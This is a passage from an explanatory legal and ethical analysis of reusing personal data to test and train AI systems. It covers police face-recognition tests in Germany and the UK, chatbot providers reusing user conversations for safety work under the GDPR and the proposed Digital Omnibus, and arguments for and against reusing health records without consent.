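When the police process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to protect public security, the Law Enforcement Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/680) applies instead of the GDPR. Unlike the GDPR, the directive takes effect through national laws, so the details vary between countries.

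Article 4(2) of the directive lets the police reuse data for another police purpose if EU or national law authorises them to process the data for that purpose and the processing is necessary and proportionate. The police do not have to weigh the five factors in the GDPR's compatibility test, so detectives can easily use a burglary file in a murder case. But if no law authorises the new purpose, safeguards cannot make the reuse lawful.

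Article 10 sets stricter rules for biometric data used to identify someone, and for data on ethnicity, health and the other special categories. The police may process such data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or use data the person has manifestly made public. Only legal authorisation is realistic for a software test. The directive gives people no general right to object.

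It is debatable whether testing software is a police purpose or ordinary procurement. If it is procurement, Article 9(1) of the Law Enforcement Directive allows police data to be used only if EU or national law authorises it, and the GDPR governs that use. A police force needs a supporting law on either view.

### Police data in a sandbox

Article 59 of the AI Act gives most developers a legal basis for reusing personal data in a sandbox, but it does not do so for the police. Under Article 59(2), law enforcement authorities may process personal data in a sandbox for police purposes only on the basis of a specific EU or national law. They must also meet the same ten conditions as other developers.

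One of those conditions, the ban on measures affecting the people in the data, would be difficult for the police. A test of face-recognition software might show that two custody photos filed under different names are of the same person, who is wanted under one of those names. The hospital faced a similar problem when its model flagged an illness that doctors had missed, but the patient in that case would probably welcome being told. A police force would need to settle in advance whether its testers may pass on such a match, and under which law.

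If a national law already allows the police to test software on their own files, they have little reason to enter a sandbox and accept the ten conditions. What that law permits therefore matters most.

### The BKA's test with 4.8 million photos

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) ran a large test of this kind without a law written for it. The BKA has used face recognition since 2008 to search INPOL-Z, the central police information system. In 2016 it set up a project group to look for better software, because a 2014 study by the US standards institute NIST suggested that more powerful algorithms existed.

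The Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research (IGD) evaluated four commercial systems for the BKA. Each system searched about 4.8 million frontal photos of about 3 million people and returned 100 candidates per search, the kind of list that forensic experts check by eye (Fraunhofer IGD, *Evaluierungsbericht IGD-EB-2019-01*, 2019). The journalist Matthias Monroy reported in 2020 that the photos came from INPOL-Z, which mainly holds pictures the police take when they formally record a suspect's identity.

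The public learned of the test in 2021 through a freedom of information request by Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Marx also wrote to the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), who took more than two years to answer. The reply, *Datenschutz beim Bundeskriminalamt (BKA)* (2023), called using personal data to test IT products problematic and found that a legal basis was lacking. The photos were biometric data, so the BKA needed either a law or the consent of the people shown.

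The BKA disagreed, according to heise online's *BKA on software tests with millions of police photos*, and relied on the GDPR rather than police law. It cited the legal-obligation basis in Article 6(1)(c) and the substantial-public-interest exception in Article 9(2)(g), together with section 64 of the Federal Data Protection Act, on the security of data processing. In effect, the BKA argued that its duty to process data securely and reliably obliged it to test.

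This argument is reasonable for testing software the BKA already used, but weaker for comparing products it had not bought, because section 64 is a general duty that does not mention such comparisons.

The commissioner's office later softened its position. A spokesperson told heise online that the police may test on the basis of Article 6 of the GDPR and must evaluate face-recognition software regularly to prevent errors and discrimination. The spokesperson added that choosing the wrong legal basis does not necessarily make the processing unlawful. The spokesperson also pointed to section 49 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which lets police data serve other purposes if a legal provision allows it, and suggested that the GDPR could be that provision. This reasoning is close to circular, because Article 6(1)(c) depends on an obligation in another law. The office still called the legal situation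 unsatisfactory and asked for a specific law.

### Did the photos leave the BKA?

The first reports, including heise online's *Facial recognition*, stated that the BKA had given the photos to Fraunhofer. The BKA denies this and assured the commissioner that it had never sent Fraunhofer any personal data. heise online's *Biometric tests with police data* gives the BKA's account of its precautions. Staff carried the photos on an encrypted drive to a password-protected computer in a locked room. The computer was never connected to the internet or to other police systems, and staff disabled its USB ports after loading the photos. Fraunhofer's experts did enter the room, under BKA supervision.

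If that account is right, the security was good, and similar to that of a test that an outside auditor writes and the organisation's own staff run. But good security does not resolve the objection that no law authorised the test.

Janik Besendorf, an IT security expert, is now asking a court to decide. Police photographed Besendorf in 2018 over an allegation of trespass, and the picture went into INPOL-Z. After an unsuccessful complaint to the data protection authority, Besendorf sued the BKA at the Wiesbaden administrative court in September 2025, with the Chaos Computer Club's support. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges German police misusing facial recognition images for system tests* covers the claim. Besendorf has not yet asked the police to delete the photos, because that would destroy the evidence. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

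### The law Germany now proposes

The federal government wants to end the uncertainty with its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a bill on digital investigative powers that it sent to parliament in May. A new section 22(3) of the BKA Act would let the BKA use personal data it already holds to develop, check, change or train IT products, including self-learning systems. The Federal Police, who guard borders and railways, would get nearly identical powers. The government justifies the powers by saying that developing software can take several rounds of testing, some of which need real data.

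The bill is looser than Article 59 on most points:

| Issue | Article 59, in a sandbox | Proposed section 22(3) and (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Need for real data | Other data cannot effectively meet a high-risk requirement | Necessary for the BKA's tasks, "in particular" because it needs unaltered data, or because anonymising or pseudonymising them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| Excluded data | No type of data by name | No training on data from bugged homes or secret searches of computers |
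| Sharing | Only as data protection law allows | With public and private bodies in Germany and certain bodies abroad, if the recipients are bound to secrecy and use the data only for the same purpose |
| Decisions about people | Banned | No express ban |
| Deletion | When participation or the retention period ends | No special deadline |
| Discrimination | Provider must watch for high risks to rights | BKA must ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither develop nor come into use |

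The words "in particular" make the two reasons examples, so the BKA could argue that it needs real data for some other reason. The paragraph's ban on data from bugged homes and searched computers covers training and sharing but not testing inside the BKA. The bill also does not exclude data on victims and witnesses. Without a deadline for deleting test data, a copy of a photo in a test set could outlast the original, which the police must delete from INPOL after a set period. The general rules on deletion and the commissioner's supervision would still apply.

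The civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) objects that the bill sets low hurdles for training AI on large amounts of police data, some of it highly sensitive. The German Informatics Society, Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), had already gone further and rejected any training or testing of police analysis systems on personal data, arguing that crimes differ too much for software that looks for statistical patterns to predict them reliably or give investigators useful leads. That argument concerns crime analysis and applies poorly to face recognition, where a tester can check whether the software found the right person.

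The data protection authorities have concentrated on other parts of the package, which would let the police search the internet for faces and link their databases for automated analysis. In a press release on the federal bills, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the German authorities' joint conference, asked for narrow limits on methods, such as excluding AI that people cannot control throughout. At a parliamentary hearing on 21 September, the federal commissioner and almost all the other experts except the police representatives wanted changes (Köver 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*). The hearing was mainly about face searches and data analysis, so the testing clause has had less scrutiny than its scope deserves.

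Four days later parliament passed a new Federal Police Act (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026), but that is the act the May bill would amend. In December the surveillance package was still only planned, according to *Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!* (2026) by Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which is raising money for a constitutional complaint against it. Many of the 16 German states are also widening police powers to accommodate AI (Jennissen, *KI für alle*, 2026).

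### What a test can find

The bill would forbid discriminatory algorithms, but the BKA could comply only by measuring how often its software fails for different groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows what such a measurement involves. It tested the Cognitec software that UK police use to search the Police National Database for people seen in photos or video stills.

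The laboratory used two sets of pictures. The first showed 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. The organisers recruited them from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers gave informed consent and posed for custody-style photos, snapshots and selfies. The second set was a reference database of about 180,000 real custody photos of about 116,000 people, supplied by London's Metropolitan Police and balanced by ethnicity and gender. The laboratory reports consent only for the volunteers.

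The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. With no minimum score, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but it always returns its closest matches, even when the person is not in the database. A minimum score, or threshold, prevents many of these false matches but also excludes some correct ones. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches and made no false matches. At 0.8, it found the right person in 99.0%, but 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match.

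These averages hid large differences between groups:

| Group | Volunteers | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | False match, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 99.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 60 | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 83.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 82 | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| White men | 86 | 90.5% | 0.0% |

The test included only 60 Black women, so their actual false-match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white women. People under 42 also had many more false matches than older people.

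A false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the search photo. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched at a threshold of 0.7 if searches followed arrest figures for England and Wales. Asian men made up about 7% of the arrests it counted but would be 27% of the false top matches. This gives the police a better argument than the hospital had, because the people whose photos make the test possible are also the people a biased system would endanger.

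### Could volunteers have replaced the custody photos?

Consent can cover an entire test. Only volunteers took part in an earlier German trial of live face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, according to the Bundesregierung's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz*. Relying on volunteers works for testing whether cameras recognise people already enrolled in the system.

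Testing only on volunteers' photos works badly for false matches, which are rare for any one pair of faces and become common only in a large database. A false-match rate of 2.7% against 180,000 photos implies a risk of about 1 in 6.6 million for each comparison. If the British laboratory had compared its 3,914 search photos with only the 401 volunteers, it could have expected about 0.2 false matches, so it would probably have found none and detected no bias.

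The same arithmetic helps explain why the BKA wanted millions of photos. At a threshold of 0.85, the British software made a false match in 0.2% of searches. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photos, about 106 times as many as the test database. If every comparison had the same independent risk, the false match rate there would be 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁶, or about 19%. The real figure would probably be lower, because false matches cluster on certain faces, but nobody can work out how much lower from the small test alone.

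Under a strict-necessity standard, a police force has a good case for using some real photos but a weaker one for using nearly all of them. The BKA's reference set was about 27 times the size of the British one. The BKA would have to show that a smaller set could not have ranked the four products reliably, or that it needed to know how they performed at full scale.

The EU's bias-detection rule could cover a test like the British one, but its ban on sharing the data would make using an outside laboratory risky. The rule would not cover a general comparison of accuracy like the BKA's.

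### After the bias was found

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that British forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only days before the evaluation came out in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A law that permits testing on police files could require the police to send the results to the regulator. The German bill has no such requirement.

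The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. How reassuring that is depends on the size of the test, because a small test can miss real bias. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software made false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and 0.0% of those for white women, but the National Physical Laboratory judged the differences at that setting not statistically significant. Adding volunteers would help more than adding custody photos to show whether such a gap is real, and testers can ask volunteers for consent.

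## May AI companies reuse customers' data to make their models safer?

Unlike people photographed by police, chatbot users choose to type their messages, but usually to get an answer rather than to help build a product. One of our hospital group's patients might ask a chatbot whether chest pain after a meal is serious, and mention a heart condition and the medication they take for it. The company behind the chatbot may want to keep that conversation, partly to make its models safer.

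### Why developers want real conversations

Developers can learn how people misuse a model only by looking at how they use it. Someone planning a fraud rarely says so, and may spread the work over many harmless-looking requests. Developers also train filters, smaller models that flag or block dangerous requests. They test new models on old conversations too, for example by replaying one up to the user's last message and letting the new model answer. Invented tests are a weaker guide because nobody can think of everything users will try.

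Real data matter most for measuring false alarms. Suppose users seek help with a serious crime in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminal ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff would read roughly 1,000 harmless conversations for every criminal one. To reduce false alarms, the developer has to know how ordinary people write, and realistic examples of that are hard to invent.

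The developer can estimate how often the filter flags harmless conversations from a sample of the 10 million. If the filter flags none of 30,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Under the GDPR, a developer that keeps everything has to explain why a sample would not be enough.

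### What happens after a user opts out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its consumer terms in August 2025 and asked users to choose whether it could train models on their chats. Under the privacy policy that took effect that September, Anthropic could still use some conversations from users who refused. These included conversations it had flagged for safety review, which it could use to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research, and conversations users had sent in as feedback.

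OpenAI's 2025 terms for ChatGPT were similar. Users could switch off training or open a "temporary chat", which OpenAI did not train on. But the company kept temporary chats for up to 30 days and could review them for abuse. Companies revise such terms often, so these may have changed.

After a user opts out, a company might still read a flagged chat to stop an account from spreading malware, which protects a service in use. If it then trains a model on the chat, it is developing a product, even if the product is a filter. Broad wording such as "safety research" covers both uses. Users also have a legal right to object, which is separate from the opt-out switch and exists whether or not a company offers one.

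AI companies usually accept stricter limits on reusing business customers' data than consumers' data. In 2025, OpenAI did not train on business data by default, though it kept most data sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days to detect abuse. If our hospital group bought a chatbot for its staff, the AI company would normally be our processor, but it would become a controller and need its own legal basis if it used our conversations for its own safety research.

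### Why companies rely on legitimate interests

Private developers can rarely use the public-interest grounds, because no law gives them a public task. Customers' consent is not enough either, because a conversation about a divorce, for example, also contains data about the spouse, who has not consented. Most companies therefore rely on legitimate interests. Cornelißen notes that AI providers often do so for training, although lawyers have disputed whether they can.

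The EDPB addressed that dispute in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection authority. It accepted that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models, and applied the test's three conditions to both.

A legitimate interest must be lawful, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include building a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraudulent content or behaviour, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. A company that wants to catch requests for malware could model its stated interest on the last two, but "making AI safe" would probably be too vague.

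The reuse must be **necessary**, meaning the developer has no less intrusive way to reach its goal, such as training without personal data. The volume of data matters too, so the 30,000 conversations in the filter example are much easier to defend than the 10 million.

In the balancing test, the company weighs its interest against the effects on people. It considers how private the data are, what people could reasonably expect, and what it has done to reduce the harm. Someone who reports a bad answer expects an employee to read it, but a person who confides a diagnosis probably does not expect it to be used to train a later model. A privacy notice helps, but the EDPB held that a notice alone does not create a reasonable expectation.

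Protective measures can tip the balance in a company's favour, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB suggested measures such as masking personal details, leaving time between collection and training so that people can object, and letting them opt out without giving a reason. In its final guidelines on legitimate interests, the EDPB also requires a controller to complete and document the whole assessment before processing the data, and warns against choosing this legal basis just because it seems less demanding than the others.

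A company that trains on chats without explicit consent is on weaker ground under the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data (Article 9) than under its requirement for a legal basis (Article 6). Chats with a general chatbot contain a great deal about health, religion and sex, and the CJEU held in a 2023 case involving Meta that the ban can apply to a whole dataset collected in bulk if it contains a single sensitive item. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" hardly fits a private chat.

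### When a model is anonymous, and when its training was unlawful

The Irish authority also asked when a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The EDPB said that such models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data through ordinary queries. The assessment covers every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. Developers can support their claim with evidence such as data filtering, training methods that limit memorisation, and the results of simulated attacks.

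The last question was what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully. The EDPB distinguished three situations:

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the same company goes on to use it | The authority decides case by case whether training and use are separate purposes, and how far the original breach affects the later use |
| The model contains personal data, and another organisation uses it | That organisation should have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully |
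| The model is genuinely anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not make later processing unlawful |

An authority can still punish the unlawful training in all three cases. It can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the company to delete part of the dataset. If those measures are not enough, it can order deletion of the whole dataset or of the model.

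For our hospital group, a check would mean asking a chatbot supplier where its training data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. The third situation gives developers a good reason to prevent memorisation. Awkwardly, it would also let a company that collected conversations unlawfully keep using its model after making it anonymous, unless an authority ordered otherwise.

### How the AI clause left the Data Omnibus and came back

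In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. EAIF (2026), an industry group, summarises the conditions as the usual balancing test, stronger safeguards, data minimisation and a right to object that companies could not override.

The EDPB and EDPS responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, they saw no need to add the legal basis but did not oppose it in principle if it came with safeguards. They objected mainly to a different change, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The member states dropped that change.

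The member states also rejected Article 88c at first. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a second compromise text explicitly opposed it. But by late May, Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported new wording that let AI rely on legitimate interests. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that the May draft still left out the article and moved much of the reform into recitals and future EDPB guidance.

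*Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that governments were due to agree a position in June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time. In September, a leaked draft from Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, put the clause back into the main text as Article 88bis. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October and approved a revised text (ST 14756/2026) on 21 October.

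Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's complaints concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not the AI clause.

Parliament's lead negotiators, Kaljurand and Salla, are still working through more than 1,500 amendments (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Kaljurand has ruled out any compromise on data protection, while Salla wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Negotiations with the Council cannot start until Parliament settles its position, which it plans to do in February 2027. Companies will therefore have to work with the current GDPR for some time.

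### What the Council's clause would change

Cornelißen describes Article 88bis as allowing a company to process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). That provision's balancing test still applies. Article 88bis deals with the legal basis, so a company that wanted to train on ten-year-old support messages would apparently still have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the old one.

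The Council's text gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's original proposal. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the right in the original proposal as unconditional. The Council refers instead to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR, which requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets the company refuse on compelling grounds. Cornelißen reads the Council text as extending the right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, which would go beyond the current right.

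ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European teachers' unions, lists other protections that the September draft deleted, including the Commission's exclusion for children and its rules on minimisation and transparency. The GDPR's general rules on these points still apply. Under the ordinary balancing test, a child's interests weigh more heavily than an adult's, but companies could still argue that their own interests outweigh the child's.

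### Sensitive data left in by accident

The Omnibus would also add an exception to the ban on using sensitive data for data that incidentally end up and remain in a training set, but not for data that a company collects on purpose. A company that finds incidental sensitive data would have to delete them. If it could not do so for technical reasons, it would have to keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

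Suppose a developer collects a million customer-service messages to train a chatbot, and a few thousand mention an illness. The exception could cover those messages if the developer had tried to filter them out and deleted any it found later. It would not cover a developer that picked out conversations about suicide to train a filter that recognises users in danger, because that developer would be including health data on purpose. The exception would therefore help with ordinary product training more than with some of the most valuable safety work.

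Data from chatbot users may be treated even more strictly. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that an earlier draft excluded data collected through prompts from the exception. Cornelißen mentions no such limit in the October text. If the final law included that limit, companies could use the exception for material from the internet but not for their users' conversations.

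### The case for the clause

The Council of the EU and the Commission present the clause as a clarification. A June draft of the Council's negotiating mandate records the Commission's assurance that the proposal was not meant to weaken protection, and describes the wider package as a way to stimulate innovation and cut compliance costs. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne making the same argument for the October text.

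The think tank CERRE argues in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that doubt about the legal basis has held back AI development in Europe, and that the clause would confirm that large-scale training does not always need consent. It also argues that developers and the people in the data share some interests, including correcting bias. Misuse detection could be another example, since users benefit when a filter trained on scammers' chats reduces the number of scam messages they receive.

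Opinion 28/2024 weakens the argument that the clause would give companies legal certainty, because the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible legal basis. Companies are uncertain about how the balancing test will come out for a particular dataset, and the clause cannot resolve that as long as the test remains.

### The case against it

The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the clause a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies could use nearly everything they have collected, including decades-old messages and data about people who were never their customers. The group considers the references to the right to object and to technical safeguards empty because the law already requires both. It also expects the reform to benefit mainly large US companies, which have the most data and money, rather than the European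 firms it is supposed to help.

noyb goes too far when it describes the processing as automatically lawful, since the clause refers to a legal basis with a balancing test built in. But it has a point about the safeguards. The EDPB counts protective measures in a company's favour only if they go beyond existing duties, and the Council text does not appear to demand any that do.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* makes a more careful objection, warning that a specific rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. A judge weighing a company's interest against a user's privacy might reasonably infer that lawmakers singled out AI because they wanted it to count for more. If the rule does not affect how judges weigh these interests, the GDPR does not need it, and if it does, it is more than a clarification.

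Some governments shared these doubts. Ströbele Romero reports that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a rule for one technology in an otherwise technology-neutral law. In written comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia warned that the AI exception for sensitive data could lead to legal fragmentation.

The people who would apply the rule are not all in favour either. Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations develop and operate AI on personal data without obtaining consent. The survey is small and covers one industry, and its question describes something current law already allows in some cases.

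### Would safety work get special treatment?

The Council's clause does not distinguish between safety work and other development. A company would cite the same article whether it was training a filter against child abuse material or a model to write better adverts.

Any difference between safety work and general training would have to come from the balancing test. A safety project serves a stronger interest because it protects other users and the public as well as the company. It can also often use less data, for instance only flagged conversations and a random sample for comparison. But these advantages apply only if the company keeps the safety project separate from general training. If it adds flagged chats to the general training set, it is hard to argue that the public interest in stopping fraud justifies the whole use.

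For safety, the most important difference between the two texts is the right to object. A fraudster could object to further use of their own chats. Under the Commission's unconditional right, the company would have had to comply, possibly even for monitoring, since the proposal covered the operation of AI as well as its development. Under the Council's version, the company could refuse on compelling grounds. The Council's weaker right therefore suits misuse detection better, but it also lets a company cite "safety" to refuse people who have done nothing wrong. A law could meet both concerns, though neither text does, by making the right unconditional for training and allowing refusals only for detecting specific kinds of abuse.

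Another part of the Council's position might help outside safety researchers. Cornelißen explains that, under a new Article 25a, coded data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. A developer could then send coded conversations to an independent laboratory, and the GDPR might not apply to the laboratory's work, though it would still apply to a contractor working on the developer's behalf. Conversations are hard to code well, however, because people mention their employer, street or child's name in the text.

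Companies also have two narrower routes. Safety research that they carry out independently and publish might count as scientific research, and Article 4a(2) of the AI Act already lets them use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in any model.

### Do the AI Act's duties supply a legal basis?

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has placed extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

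A provider could argue that it needs real conversations to meet these duties, and so rely on the GDPR's legal-obligation basis instead of legitimate interests. Users would then lose their right to object.

The argument that Article 55 of the AI Act permits this reuse is weak for most testing. The article does not mention personal data, and a law that supports this basis must make the purpose of the processing clear. Testers can also write hostile prompts themselves. Under Recital 63, the Act should not be read as a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one. The argument is stronger for incident reporting, because a company cannot describe a serious incident without examining what happened. Even there, the duty covers the records of that incident, not a permanent archive of everyone's chats.

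Article 55 can still help a provider that relies on legitimate interests, because meeting a legal duty to reduce serious risks is plainly a legitimate interest and counts in the provider's favor in the balancing test. But it does not lift the ban on using sensitive data, so a developer that wants to test how its model answers people in a mental-health crisis would need those people's explicit consent, or another exception, before using their real conversations.

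## Is it fair to reuse people's data without asking them?

Fairness is a separate question from legality, because a company can meet every condition in the GDPR and still treat people unfairly, and illegal reuse may leave everyone better off. Most of the literature on fairness concerns health records, and the main disagreement is over whether people owe it to others to let their records be used.

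### The case for reuse without consent

Every patient our hospital group treats benefits from what doctors learned from earlier patients. A patient who keeps their own records out of later research uses this shared knowledge without adding to it. The argument from solidarity is that people who share a health system should accept small burdens for each other.

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, argue that people have a duty to share their health data. They start from the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by ought to save even if it means muddying their clothes. Their "collective duty of easy rescue" applies when many people can each bear a small burden and together bring others a large benefit. If everyone could end a blood shortage by posting a few millilitres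 of blood, everyone ought to do it. They think sharing health records is usually just as small a burden, so research with minimal risk should not need consent.

They also argue that asking for consent damages the research. After consent became a requirement for Hamburg's cancer registry, registrations fell by 70% and research using the registry stopped. In one review of consent studies, only about half of patients agreed to the use of their records. Those who refused differed from those who agreed in age, income, health and other respects, and the differences were too unpredictable to correct for.

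In the hospital's test, the model missed 18% of seriously ill minority patients (9 of 50) and 8% of majority patients. Suppose the hospital asks for consent and half of each group agrees, but the missed minority patients are angry and only 3 of the 9 say yes. If 22 of the other 41 agree, the measured miss rate is 3 in 25, or 12%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. If 7 of the missed patients agreed instead, because they wanted to expose the problem, the rate would be 7 in 25, or 28%, and the hospital could not tell which had happened.

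Researchers disagree about how large this distortion usually is. Rothstein and Shoben calculated that it is small and that statistical methods can reduce it further. Groenwold and colleagues reworked their hypothetical study and found that it could be very large. Researchers can seldom check because they never see the records of people who refuse.

Leaving a system untested also imposes a risk on people without asking them. If the hospital used the model without checking it, the model would miss about 9 of every 50 seriously ill minority patients, compared with 4 if it missed them at the same rate as majority patients.

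The duty of easy rescue applies only if the burden on each person is small. Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate that American healthcare providers exposed the records of about 1 person in 5,000 each year, and compare this with the risk of side effects from vaccines. They leave out breaches at outside data-management firms because, they argue, such firms do not do research, but AI projects often rely on these firms. Including those breaches raises the annual average to about 1.07 million records in a population of 319 million, or 1 person in 300, so the risk depends heavily on who holds the data. Even the higher figure may overstate the risk added by research, because most of these breaches had nothing to do with research.

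Porsdam Mann and colleagues would still require consent for riskier studies, such as those on rare diseases, unless asking is impracticable and the public benefit is overwhelming. In those cases, they would require researchers to inform the public and compensate anyone harmed.

### The case against

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that each setting in which people disclose information has norms about who may pass on what, to whom and on what terms. A transfer that breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. A patient who tells a triage nurse about drug use does so in confidence, to get treatment. If the hospital sends that fact to a software company, the recipient and the terms have changed.

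The theory allows for new practices that serve the purposes of the setting. A hospital that uses patient records to check whether its own triage tool is safe is still pursuing patients' health. That is much harder to say of a company that uses the same records to build a product for insurers.

Ploug (2020) replies to Porsdam Mann and colleagues in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, objecting that they stretch a duty to prevent harm into a duty to do any good that requires little sacrifice. A passer-by must save a drowning child, but need not buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, even if the toy is cheap and would delight the child. Some research prevents harm, but some only confirms what doctors know, finds nothing or never reaches patients.

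Ploug argues that contributing to research is at most an "imperfect" duty. People ought to help others but may choose whom they help and how, so someone who gives blood but withholds their medical records has done nothing wrong. A 2026 review, *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, describes a similar argument by Müller that data sharing lacks the direct obligation between two people that makes rescue a duty.

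Supporters of reuse point out that states already make people pay tax and serve on juries. Ploug answers that money contains no information about its owner and can be spent on anything, whereas a health record is about one person and contributes directly to a particular project. Someone who opposes embryo selection on religious grounds may accept that their taxes pay for it, yet reasonably object if their own fertility records are used to build software for it. The objection stands even if nobody leaks the records, because the hospital would still be using the person for an end they reject without giving them a say.

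Some evidence supports the worry that patients will hold back information. Ploug cites studies in which 12 to 15% of patients kept information from health staff because of privacy concerns. If reuse made more patients do so, medical records would become less accurate for everyone who relies on them, including AI developers.

Ploug also points to harms that good security cannot prevent. One study found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 more a year than the average person, a result that could strengthen calls to spend less on treating them. This is a real concern, but individual consent does little to address it, because researchers could do the same study with volunteers and the result would affect every obese person, including those who had refused. The concern is a better argument for outside review of research questions than for asking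 each patient for consent.

The case for an easy rescue is weakest when a company gets most of the benefit. Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, report that companies increasingly train models on therapy transcripts and often rely on terms of service that obscure this. They compare this practice to the case of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells transformed medicine after researchers took them without consent in 1951. A patient whose therapy notes leak bears the harm alone, while the company owns the product and sets its price. Larrauri and colleagues want a separate opt-in for training and a role for patients in governing the data.

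### When the test is meant to protect the people it records

Testing for bias puts an extra burden on minorities, because the hospital has to know who belongs to a group before it can check whether the model fails its members. Lawmakers restricted data about group membership partly to prevent discrimination. In 1973 the Council of Europe advised that information which might lead to unfair discrimination should generally not be recorded. Minorities have reason to agree. In the occupied Netherlands, officials used population records to find Jewish residents for deportation.

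*De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against a GDPR exception for bias testing. The argument in favour is that an organisation that holds the data can find discrimination and then fix the system or stop using it. The arguments against are that many people dislike having such data stored even if nobody looks at them, that the data may leak, that the police may later demand them, and that organisations may use fairness as a pretext for collecting more. Testing also does not guarantee a remedy, because developers do not always know how to make a system fair.

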